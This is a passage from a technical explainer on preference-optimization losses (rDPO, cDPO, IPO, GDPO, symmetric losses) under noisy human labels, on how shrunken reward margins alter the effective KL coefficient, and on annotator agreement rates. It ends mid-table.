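3. In the average of the two, the L(−z) terms are −(1 − ε)ε and +ε(1 − ε), which cancel.
4. The L(z) terms add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, and the division turns this into 1.

The average is exactly L(z), the loss on the clean label (Lemma 3.1 in the paper). With unlimited data, the loss is therefore lowest at the clean margin, which is 2 in the example. The same correction works for a reward model, and the full procedure, with PPO as the second stage, is called rPPO.

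The formula is equivalent to label smoothing with a negative rate, α = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −⅓ at a flip rate of 0.2. Because the rate is negative, rDPO moves the target share away from one half, not toward it as ordinary smoothing does.

The paper's Lemma 3.2 makes the same comparison using gradient weights. The cDPO weight is the standard weight minus ε, and the rDPO weight is the standard weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε). rDPO therefore makes larger updates on every label, including the flipped ones, where the updates go the wrong way. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the net update still moves the margin toward the clean margin.

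Because σ(−z) is never negative, the rDPO weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 0.1, 0.33 at 0.2 and 2 at 0.4. At z = 5 the standard weight has dropped to 0.007, while the rDPO weight at ε = 0.2 is still 0.34, about 50 times as large. The rDPO loss falls toward minus infinity as z grows, so if a model memorizes a label, the margin keeps growing at a steady rate until training stops. Lemma 3.1 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average over possible flips, and a model can memorize the flips that actually happened. The paper's guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed bound.

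Even with several labels per pair, rDPO and the mixture can still lack a finite minimizing margin for a pair considered alone. This happens when the corrected share, (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for an observed share q, reaches 1. At ε = 0.2, it reaches 1 when eight of ten labels favor A. If ten annotators labeled the example pair, eight or more would favor A about 46% of the time. The standard loss lacks a finite minimizing margin only when all ten agree, which happens about 4% of the time.

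Chowdhury and colleagues also criticize the mixture because its expected value on noisy labels differs from the clean loss. Both losses still have their minimum at the same margin, so training on either one targets that margin. With a correct flip rate and plenty of data, the mixture is even preferable under standard likelihood theory, because no well-behaved estimator has a smaller error in large samples. rDPO has the advantage that its gradient does not vanish on labels to which the model assigns very low probability, but its loss has no lower bound.

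| Loss | Gradient weight of one label | Fitted margin in the example | Margin on one memorized label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | σ(−z) | 0.99 | Grows ever more slowly, no limit |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | σ(−z) − 0.2 | 0.56 | Stops at 1.39 |
| Mixture, ε = 0.2 | σ(−z) × 0.6σ(z) / (0.2 + 0.6σ(z)) | 2 | Grows ever more slowly, no limit |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | σ(−z) + 0.33 | 2 | Grows steadily, no limit |

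Papers name these losses inconsistently. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, group rDPO with other robust losses and say the technique is also known as label smoothing, even though the two make opposite corrections in their own comparison of gradient weights. Some later papers print the smoothing formula under the name rDPO. It is safer to identify the loss by its formula, where a plus sign between the two terms means smoothing and a minus sign with a division by 1 − 2ε means the noise correction.

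### The cost of correcting

Correcting the loss restores the size of the margin but not the information lost to flipped labels. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, at a flip rate of ε, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy comparisons as DPO needs clean ones to guarantee the same reward. That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.4. It comes from an upper bound on the error, which assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in some features of the text and that the reference model's answers cover those features well.

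For a single pair, one can calculate exactly how many more labels the correction requires than would be needed without flips, and the increase depends on the margin. At a flip rate of 0.2, nearly tied answers require 2.8 times as many labels, while the example pair requires 5.2 times as many because flips also add disagreement where annotators were close to unanimous. The mixture and rDPO require the same number of labels on a single pair, since both compute the same corrected share.

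Large margins also make the rDPO loss noisier. Label flips add variance proportional to the square of the margin z, so doubling the margin quadruples that variance. At z = 2 and ε = 0.2, the loss on a comparison whose clean label favors A has a standard deviation of 1.33, about ten times its mean of 0.13.

### A wrong guess of the flip rate

Both corrections need a flip rate, and a wrong one gives a wrong margin. For the example pair, whose true rate is 0.2, the mixture and rDPO would both settle at these values:

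| Assumed flip rate | Fitted margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 0.15 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 |
| 0.27 | 5.7 |
| 0.28 | No finite value |

Overestimating the noise rate is worse than underestimating it. An underestimate of five percentage points lowers the margin by 0.44, while an equal overestimate raises it by 1.10. Once the assumed rate passes 27.2%, the share of labels that actually favor B, fewer labels favor B than the assumed noise alone would produce, and the margin grows without limit. Larger margins are more sensitive to errors in the assumed rate. If the true rate is 20% and the assumed rate is 22%, the loss has no finite minimum for any pair with a true margin above 3.4. A reward model that shares its weights across many pairs will reduce this effect, because an extreme margin on one pair has to fit with the others, but the bias is still upward.

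The noise rate used in the correction also has to exclude genuine disagreement between annotators. If everyone who chose B actually preferred it, correcting for a noise rate of 0.2 would wrongly raise the margin from 0.99 to 2.

Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory and propose tuning it in practice by cross-validation, which requires a score for comparing candidate rates on held-out data. Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the overall scale of the margins. The rDPO losses at two assumed rates aren't comparable, because each rate defines a different loss. The mixture assigns a probability to every recorded label, so its held-out likelihoods are comparable across rates. But when most comparisons are close, flips and small margins produce nearly the same likelihoods, for the reason Chatterjee and colleagues give.

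Label smoothing with any positive α lowers the fitted margin further, so it can't recover the clean margin even when the true flip rate is known. If the flip rate is uncertain, a noise-corrected loss with a deliberately low estimate of it seems the more sensible compromise, because it recovers part of the lost margin with less risk of runaway margins.

### IPO

Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids log-odds. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that under DPO, a pair whose labels all favor A has no finite Bradley-Terry margin, so the best policy never produces B, whatever the KL coefficient. With only a few labels, all of them can easily favor A even if the true preference is 80%. They argue that ordinary RLHF is less affected because reward models tend to underfit such one-sided data.

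The KL penalty stays effective when an answer's reward is its probability of beating an answer drawn from some fixed policy, because that probability can't exceed 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the formula for the best policy under this reward. Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(average win probability / KL coefficient), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

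Measured in the same units as the DPO margin, β times the difference in log-ratios, the IPO loss is

(z − ½)².

Its gradient weight is 1 − 2z. This is zero at z = ½ and negative above it, so a memorized label stops at ½. If a share q of labels favors A, the target is ½ for those labels and −½ for the rest, and a squared loss settles at the average:

z = (2q − 1)/2.

Uniform flips multiply 2q − 1 by exactly 1 − 2ε. In the example, they shrink the margin from 0.38 to 0.23, a factor of 0.6. These margins are differences in win probability, so 0.38 isn't directly comparable to the log-odds margin of 2.

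With more than two answers, the IPO margin between any two is the difference between their average win rates. If the dataset draws both answers of each pair independently from the same policy, label flips shrink every average win rate's distance from one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε. All IPO margins shrink by the same factor and keep their proportions, whereas Bradley-Terry margins shrink unevenly. Multiplying the KL coefficient by 1 − 2ε exactly undoes the IPO shrinkage.

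The bounded target also makes IPO safer when labels are scarce. In one of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' examples, the reference model picks each of two answers half the time, and answer A wins every comparison. Training with DPO produces a policy that always picks A, whatever the KL coefficient. With IPO, the policy picks A 62% of the time at a coefficient of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.1. They also trained small policies on three answers, with each pair compared once. At every coefficient they tried, the DPO policy converged on the answer that won both its comparisons, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the reference model when the coefficient was large.

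Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the rDPO correction also applies to IPO. Working through the algebra shows that it only moves the target for one label from ½ to ½/(1 − 2ε), or 0.83 at a flip rate of 0.2, so a memorized margin still stops growing at a finite value. The rDPO loss therefore lacks a lower bound because it subtracts one logistic loss from another, not because noise correction generally removes the bound.

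### Soft labels and geometric averaging

Some datasets record how many annotators preferred each answer, or how confident an AI judge was. These records give an estimated probability s, between 0.5 and 1, that the favored answer is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls s a soft label.

The paper describes cDPO as a way to use soft labels, with 1 − s as the smoothing rate for each pair. The formula is the same as before, but its effect on the margin can be quite different. If seven of ten annotators prefer A, setting s = 0.7 reproduces the loss for the ten separate votes and gives the same margin, 0.85. Adding a smoothing rate on top of labels that already disagree shrinks the margin below what the votes imply.

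The paper's own method, geometric DPO (GDPO), replaces the probability of the winning answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities. The favored answer's probability gets the exponent s and the other's gets 1 − s. The losing side gets the reverse. In the difference of logarithms this amounts to multiplying the margin by 2s − 1:

L( (2s − 1) z ).

The gradient weight is (2s − 1)σ(−(2s − 1)z). At z = 0, it is 0.45 for a soft label of s = 0.95 and 0.05 for s = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the standard loss. A perfect tie (s = 0.5) contributes no gradient, whereas cDPO pulls a tied pair's margin back to zero.

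Under GDPO, the soft label determines how much a pair counts instead of setting a finite target for its margin. The pair's weight is positive unless the pair is tied, so the loss on an untied pair keeps falling as its margin grows. The seven-to-three pair has a minimizing margin of 0.85 under cDPO but none under GDPO, where its margin grows for as long as the model can fit the pair separately.

If every pair had the same soft label s, GDPO would be DPO with β multiplied by 2s − 1, and a larger β would cancel the change exactly. The paper uses a larger β for GDPO than for DPO to keep clear pairs influential. The remaining difference is how GDPO weights clear pairs relative to close ones.

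The argument for giving up the finite target is that a model that predicts preferences accurately may still not write good answers. The paper gives a toy example with 100 possible actions, a reward that changes linearly across them, and training data concentrated around two of them. The reward trained with cDPO fitted the data accurately, but the resulting policy peaked in a low-reward region where the data also peaked. DPO and GDPO put more probability on high-reward actions. This result depends on how strongly the policy is tied to the data distribution, which the example holds fixed. With a weaker tie, a reward with the right scale could also have produced a more selective policy.

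### Losses that protect only the ranking

A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), since σ(−z) + σ(z) = 1. If the average loss of some reward function on clean labels is R, its average on labels with flip rate ε is

(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

Label flips rescale and shift the average symmetric loss in the same way for every reward function, so the best reward function on clean labels is also the best on noisy ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves this, and the result does not require knowing ε. This is an advantage over rDPO and the mixture, but symmetric losses do not recover the scale of the margin.

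For a pair with share q, the average sigmoid loss is a constant plus (2q − 1)σ(−z). When q exceeds one half, this keeps falling as z grows, so the minimizing margin is infinite whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, falls linearly from z = −1 to z = 1 and is flat outside that range, so any margin of 1 or more is equally good. In both cases, the sign of the margin shows which answer the majority prefers, but its size does not indicate how large the majority is.

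The gradient weight of the sigmoid loss is σ(z)σ(−z), which peaks at 0.25 when the two responses score equally and falls toward zero as their scores move apart. In practice, margins therefore stop growing when training ends or the weight becomes negligible, and their final values depend on the learning rate and the number of steps.

The paper states that no symmetric loss recovers reward magnitudes, so it shows only that a reward with the right ranking always leads to a policy with higher true reward than the reference model. The proof needs unlimited data and a reward function flexible enough to fit any ranking. It doesn't show that the policy has the same balance between reward and KL divergence that the true reward would give.

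*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes ROPO's loss as a weighted sum of the sigmoid loss and the standard DPO loss. The DPO term restores a minimum at a finite margin, and the sigmoid term moves that minimum to a larger margin. With equal weights, the example pair's margin settles at 1.39, between the standard loss's 0.99 and the true margin of 2. A larger weight on the sigmoid term would bring it to 2, but the required weight differs from pair to pair, so ROPO doesn't reconstruct the clean margin scale.

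### A flip rate for each pair

All the corrections so far assume the same flip rate for every pair. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu and colleagues, uses the mixture likelihood but gives each pair its own ε. A small logistic model predicts ε from the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy and implicit rewards. The model uses only averages and absolute differences of these quantities, so its prediction doesn't depend on which answer the label favors.

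The gradient weight is the mixture weight computed with the pair's own estimated noise rate. It equals the standard weight when that rate is zero, and it is zero when the rate is one half. Above one half it turns negative, so training treats the recorded loser as the winner. This lets the method correct a group of labels that are mostly wrong, which no single rate below one half can do. The risk is that most annotators may have preferred the answer that the method now penalizes.

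Training alternates between the flip model and the policy. After a warm-up on the noisy labels, the policy's predictions provide the first evidence of which labels look wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip rates are accurate, the loss on noisy labels has the same minimum as the standard loss on clean labels. For the example pair, that minimum is again at a margin of 2.

Accurate flip rates are hard to estimate, however. A share of 72.8% is equally consistent with a true margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2, a margin of 0.99 and no flips, or a unanimous preference and a flip rate of 0.27. The features can separate these explanations only if they affect the flip rate differently from the margin. Length may well affect both, since long answers are tiring to compare and some people prefer them. The size of the implicit reward gap is even harder to use, because it is the margin that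 the method is trying to correct.

The paper also proves that the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters, but the proof assumes that the policy already predicts clean preferences correctly. The guarantee for the policy in turn assumes that the flip model is right, so neither result covers the case where both start out wrong.

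## What a smaller margin does at a fixed KL coefficient in theory

In the running example, the true margin between answers A and B is 2. A flip rate of 0.2 reduces the fitted margin to 0.99, and label smoothing at 0.2 reduces it further to 0.56. All three rewards rank A first, but they lead to different policies because policy training also depends on the size of the margin.

### The best policy for a given reward

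For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence has a simple form:

best policy's probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising an answer's reward by β multiplies its odds, relative to the reference model's, by e (about 2.7).

To see why this policy is the best one, call it π* and solve the formula for the reward, which gives β log(π* / reference) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π gives

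expected reward − β KL(π ‖ reference) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, that control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

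The identity also implies that any policy π, including one trained toward the wrong policy, scores β × KL(π ‖ π*) below the maximum. Kang (2026) uses this result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* to measure how well a learner has recovered the whole policy.

If noise multiplies every reward by c, the exponent in the formula for the best policy becomes c × reward / β, which equals reward / (β/c). The best policy is therefore the one that the true reward would give with a KL coefficient of β/c, the effective KL coefficient. Halving all the margins doubles this coefficient. A noise temperature T divides the margins by T, so the effective coefficient is Tβ.

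The direction of the effect is easy to get wrong because papers define β differently. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, multiplies the reward by β inside the exponential, so shrinkage lowers the effective β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the DPO coefficient as β = λ/s, where λ is the KL coefficient and s is the scale of annotator noise. If β stays fixed, λ = βs, so doubling the noise doubles the effective KL coefficient. To keep λ constant, an engineer would have to lower β as the noise increases.

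Separating λ from s requires fixing the scale of the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this by constraining the weights on several reward components to add up to 1. This makes the noise temperature identifiable, but only relative to the chosen scale.

### Two equally likely answers

Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.5. The best policy's odds of writing A are then exp(margin / 0.5). The table gives KL in nats and the reward gained over the reference model, calculated with the true margin of 2 whatever margin the policy was trained on.

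| Fitted margin | Effective KL coefficient | Probability of A | KL (nats) | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.2% | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 87.8% | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 0.56 | 1.78 | 75.5% | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Label flips halve the margin but reduce the true reward gained by only about a fifth, because with two answers the gain can't exceed 1 and the policy trained on clean labels is already close to that limit. The frequency of answer B changes more. The policy writes B about one time in 56 with clean labels, one in eight with flips, and one in four with flips and smoothing. If B is harmful rather than just less helpful, this frequency matters more than the average reward.

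After subtracting the KL penalty at the intended coefficient of 0.5, the best achievable score is 0.66. Flips lower the score to 0.59, a loss of about 10%, and flips with smoothing lower it to 0.44, a loss of a third. More data won't remove this loss, because the fitted margin converges to the wrong value.

### Many answers

Real prompts have many possible answers. Suppose that the true rewards of answers drawn from the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying a normal curve by an exponential shifts the curve without changing its width. If training multiplies all rewards by c, the best policy therefore has

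true reward gained = c s² / β,

KL = c² s² / (2β²).

With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the unshrunken reward gives a gain of 2 at a KL of 2 nats. Halving the rewards reduces the gain to 1 and the KL to 0.5. The net score, after subtracting β times the KL, falls from 1 to 0.75. In general, multiplying all rewards by c lowers the net score by a fraction (1 − c)², so the loss is small under mild shrinkage but grows to most of the score when shrinkage is severe.

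Combining the two formulas gives a gain of s√(2 KL), in which neither c nor β appears. Uniform shrinkage therefore moves the policy along a fixed curve of reward against KL. Mroueh proves that no policy can get above this curve if the rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) states more generally that varying the strength of the exponential factor traces out the best possible trade-off between reward and KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures such curves by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt.

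The rule that KL falls with c² depends on the rewards being normally distributed. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that as t = c/β increases, KL grows at a rate of t times the variance of the rewards under the current policy. For normal rewards that variance is constant, so KL grows with t². In the two-answer example the variance falls as the policy puts more probability on A, so halving the margin reduces the KL to 0.32, whereas the square rule would predict 0.15. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) derives an approximation for the gain without assuming normal rewards. While the policy stays close to the reference model, the gain is about t times the variance, so it falls in proportion to c.

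Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for any distribution, the best policy's gain in the reward it trains on exactly equals β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the policy and the reference model. When the training reward is c times the true reward, the gain in true reward is β/c times the Jeffreys divergence, so the effective KL coefficient β/c replaces β in their formula.

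### Why no single β undoes label flips

Label flips compress large margins more than small ones, so each margin has its own effective KL coefficient. Lowering β by a single factor would recover the clean policy only if noise shrank every margin by that same factor. At β = 0.5 and a flip rate of 0.2, the effective coefficient is 0.88 for a true margin of 1, 1.01 for a margin of 2 and 1.51 for a margin of 4.

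Lowering β to 0.247 would restore the correct policy for prompts with a true margin of 2. For a margin of 1, the policy would write the better answer 91% of the time instead of the correct 88%, which is too much optimization. For a margin of 4, it would write the worse answer about one time in 210 instead of one in 3,000, so the prompts where annotators should have had the least doubt would still get too little optimization.

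The mismatch can be larger when the amount of noise varies between prompts. In the earlier example, specialists label coding prompts at a noise temperature of 1 and hurried crowd workers label poetry at 3, so the effective coefficients are 0.5 for code and 1.5 for poetry. For a true margin of 2, the policy writes the better program 98% of the time but the better poem only 79% of the time. Dividing β by three would lower the effective coefficient for poetry to 0.5, but it would also lower the one for code to 0.17.

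When people disagree because they want different things, the weaker optimization that comes with a smaller margin may serve some users better, since a policy that writes A 98% of the time would rarely give the minority the answer they want. In the earlier model of varied tastes, a spread of 2 between annotators divides the average margin by 1.6 and raises the effective KL coefficient from 0.5 to 0.8.

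When a reward model links many answers, the shrinkage can be closer to a uniform rescaling. When annotators compared three equally spaced answers equally often, all the fitted margins shrank to about 40% of their true size. Dividing β by 0.4 gives an effective coefficient of about 2.5β for that prompt, so multiplying β by 0.4 undoes the shrinkage. But if an unbalanced set of comparisons has put two answers in the wrong order, no positive β can correct the error, because the policy always shifts probability toward the answer with the higher fitted reward.

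### Labels without noise

IPO was designed to avoid the opposite problem, in which the KL penalty stops limiting the policy when every label on a pair agrees. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the log-odds scale. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the margin, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At β = 0.5, either change multiplies the policy's odds of writing the better answer by 7.4. Each additional percentage point of agreement therefore moves the policy more as people get closer to unanimous.

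A larger β delays this effect but can't prevent it. Starting from an even reference model with β = 5, ten times the value in the example, a 99% preference for A leads to a policy that writes A 71% of the time. The policy would write A 94% of the time if the preference were 99.9999%, and always if it were 100%.

Uniform flips restore a limit because they guarantee that some labels favor the worse response. With a flip rate of 0.2, the odds for a pair that the model fits on its own can't exceed 4 to 1. At β = 0.5, the policy's odds can't exceed 4², or 16 to 1, so it writes A at most 94% of the time, however much better A is. At β = 0.1, the limit is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, which barely constrains the policy.

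Flips also make accidental unanimity less common when a pair has only a few labels. If five annotators label the example pair, they all agree about 53% of the time with clean labels and 21% with flips. But a pair with only one label is always unanimous, so flips don't stop a DPO policy from memorizing that label.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a reward model must underfit unanimous pairs to keep an RLHF policy close to the reference model, so in their view it is useful for margins to be smaller than the labels imply. The problem with label noise is that it shrinks margins by an amount nobody chose.

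### Reward normalization and KL targets

Many training setups rescale the reward before using it to train the policy, so smaller margins in the reward model may not affect the policy. This depends on what engineers divide the reward by and whether they do so before or after adding the KL penalty.

Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation cancels uniform shrinkage exactly. If noise multiplies the rewards by c, it also multiplies the standard deviation by c, so the ratio stays the same. Razin and colleagues describe this adjustment as common practice.

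Dividing rewards by their standard deviation doesn't restore the relative sizes of margins that flips have compressed. Suppose half the prompts have a true margin of 1 and half a true margin of 4, with the two answers to each prompt equally likely and their rewards centered on zero. After normalization, clean labels give margins of 0.69 and 2.74, while labels with a flip rate of 0.2 give 1.12 and 2.60. The policy then optimizes too strongly on the small-margin prompts and slightly too weakly on the large-margin ones.

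It is safer to subtract each prompt's average reward before computing the standard deviation used for normalization. Otherwise, the standard deviation includes differences between those averages, which comparisons within a prompt don't determine. If engineers keep recomputing the standard deviation on the policy's own answers, it falls as the policy concentrates on high-scoring answers. Dividing by it then enlarges the remaining margins, which lowers the effective KL coefficient during training.

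Engineers can get the same result by choosing β to suit the reward. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) tried KL coefficients of 5, 50 and 500 because its reward, a negative mean squared error, had a large magnitude. Engineers who try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best policy have already compensated for uniform shrinkage, perhaps without noticing it, but those who copy β from another project have not.

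Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO, normalizes rewards within each prompt. It samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward and usually divides by their standard deviation. If the KL penalty is a separate term outside this division, the division cancels any rescaling of a prompt's rewards, even when the factor differs between prompts. That would put the code and poetry prompts on the same reward scale.

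However, normalization also removes real differences in margin size. With only two possible answers, the normalized rewards depend on how many samples in the group are A, not on how much better A is. For groups of eight and β = 0.5, the reward and the KL penalty balance when the policy writes A about 99.5% of the time, whether the fitted margin is 2, 0.99, 0.56 or 0.01. Normalization therefore turns a near tie or a small error in the reward model into a strong preference. With three or more answers, it also does not correct any distortion in the relative spacing of their rewards.

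Whitening per-token rewards (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) after adding the KL penalty doesn't cancel shrinkage, because it divides the reward model's score and the penalty by the same number. For example, dividing by 2 turns a margin of 0.99 with β = 0.5 into a margin of 0.495 with β = 0.25, but the best policy still writes A 88% of the time. The division changes only the size of the updates. Subtracting the mean can also change the incentive to write long answers, because it is subtracted once per token.

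An adaptive KL target cancels uniform shrinkage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that RLHF implementations often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value. Shrunken rewards move the policy less, so the controller lowers β until the divergence reaches the target. For a target of 0.60 nats in the two-answer example, β would be 0.5 with clean labels, 0.25 with flips, and 0.14 with flips and smoothing. The policy would write A 98.2% of the time in all three cases.

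The controller usually holds only the average divergence across prompts constant, so it can't correct for differences in noise between prompts. In the code and poetry example, with equal numbers of each type of prompt, a target of 0.60 nats would lower β to about 0.22. The policy would then write the better program 99.99% of the time and the better poem 95.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for both with clean labels. Code would use part of the KL budget that poetry would have used with clean labels.

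Replacing the reference model with the current policy between rounds of training also lowers the effective coefficient. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another exponential factor. Two rounds on halved margins would therefore have the same optimum as one round on the full margins. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference model and lowering β led to similar learned rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Two procedures with the same optimum can evidently take different paths to it, and one path may exploit the reward model's errors more than the other.

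The reward scale has no effect on best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Mroueh proves, under mild assumptions, that the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 4 this bound is 0.64 nats, with or without label noise. Kang shows that picking the best answer is easier to learn than the full policy. If one answer is clearly best and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the expected loss from picking the wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, while the known bound for the full policy falls only in inverse proportion to that number.

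### Shrinkage in a finite training run

The closed-form policy is the target of training, but a real run may stop before reaching it. For PPO-style methods, the reward's contribution to the first gradient is proportional to c, so with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, halving the margins halves the policy's initial rate of change. A higher learning rate can restore that rate, but the effective KL coefficient will still be twice as large.

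Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that scales as the variance of the rewards under the initial policy, raised to the power −1/3. Since that variance is proportional to c², the bound grows by a factor of c^(−2/3), which is 1.6 for the example's flips and 2.3 for flips with smoothing. These factors apply to the minimum training time, so the actual slowdown can be greater.

Their experiments show that low separation can outweigh perfect accuracy. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several learned reward models and with an altered ground-truth reward that kept the original rankings but separated the answers less. The altered reward had perfect accuracy, but its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models. Over six passes through the prompts, training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate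 models did. The rewards were normalized, so the result is less relevant to uniform shrinkage than to label flips, which change the spacing between answers in ways that can survive normalization.

DPO has no separate reward to normalize, so noise in its labels passes directly into the policy. Kruzhilov shows that lowering β to compensate also shrinks the gradient. Before the policy has moved, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap has magnitude β/2. If β is small enough, training ends with the policy still close to the reference model.

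Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and found that KL per token was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83. At β = 0.01 it was 0.54, as expected from a stronger penalty. But at β = 0.0005 the policy hardly moved from the reference model, although the theoretical optimum is much further from it. These values of β are all far below the common setting of 0.1. AdamW, the usual optimizer, partly hides the problem by adjusting its step sizes. Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the effect without changing the optimum.

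The DPO loss is also a poor guide to choosing β. Kruzhilov reports two runs, one with β = 0.01 and one with β = 0.02, with learning rates chosen to offset the difference. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on a standard chat benchmark by about 14 percentage points. To know whether shrinkage has held a policy back, an engineer needs to measure its KL divergence and the quality of its answers.

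### Whether to restore the margin

Real reward models make errors, and a policy that optimizes harder exploits them more. Weaker optimization looked like a loss earlier because the fitted reward was assumed to be a shrunken copy of the true one, with no other errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between the results of training on the true reward and on an imperfect one grows as the errors get larger and as the KL coefficient falls. Shrinkage raises the effective coefficient, so it can narrow that gap.

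A simple extension of the normal model shows when this protection is worth having. Let the fitted reward be c times the true reward plus an unrelated error with variance v, and let an engineer multiply the whole fitted reward by a. The true rewards have variance s². The gain and the divergence become

true reward gained = a c s² / β,

KL = a² (c² s² + v) / (2β²).

The errors add to the divergence without adding to the gain. Maximizing the gain minus β times the KL gives the best multiplier:

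a = c s² / (c² s² + v).

With no errors, the multiplier is 1/c, which restores the margins exactly. It should be smaller when the errors are larger. In the table, s = 1, β = 0.5 and noise has halved the rewards, so doubling them would restore the true margins.

| Error variance v | Best multiplier | Net score, rewards left as they are | Net score, rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
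| 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −3.00 |

At an error variance of 0.25, the shrinkage from label noise is optimal, and restoring the true margins would reduce the net benefit of training to zero. At 0.01, leaving the rewards shrunken loses almost a quarter of the achievable score. Part of the error comes from having too few labels, so restoring the margins becomes more worthwhile as the dataset grows. With little data, label flips also make the margins less certain, so some of the shrinkage is useful.

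The calculation probably makes strong optimization look safer than it is. It assumes that errors are unrelated to quality and no more extreme among unusual answers. Under these assumptions, the true reward keeps rising however hard the policy optimizes. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, long training on a learned reward could eventually lower the true one. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* reports a related risk from amplifying the learning signal but not the KL penalty. The original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, even though the amplified one kept rising. Overestimating the flip rate in a noise-corrected loss could have a similar effect, since it makes margins too large while β stays the same.

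Label noise is a poor way to weaken optimization, even when that is desirable. Shrinkage is greatest where annotators disagree or where flips compress a large margin, and these aren't necessarily the prompts that the reward model gets wrong. A policy can also find high-scoring answers unlike anything the annotators compared, where the limit that flipped labels place on learned margins gives no protection. Raising β would limit the policy's movement on every prompt, by an amount the engineer can choose and test.

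## Annotator disagreement in real datasets and the reward models trained on it

Researchers can't observe a flip rate or a noise temperature directly, so they usually judge how noisy preference labels are by the agreement rate, which is how often two people comparing the same answers choose the same one. This rate is weaker evidence about margins than it seems.

### How often people agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), hired labelers chose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. On a subset with more researcher labels, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points).

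Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish agreement among labelers from agreement between labelers and researchers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes 76% as the human agreement rate for summarization, but the closest figure in the original account of data quality is 77%, which is the rate at which labelers agreed with researchers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early chat-style model that OpenAI trained on a much wider range of prompts. The labelers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't guarantee higher agreement. The test selected for people who noticed harmful content and were sensitive to the preferences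 of different groups.

Agreement also depends on the criterion. For the reward-model benchmark *RMB* (2024), students agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% about which was less harmful. The last two columns of the table below show the choice probability and margin that each rate implies if every pair is equally disputed.

| Who was compared | Agreement | Choice probability | Margin |
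|---|---|---|---|
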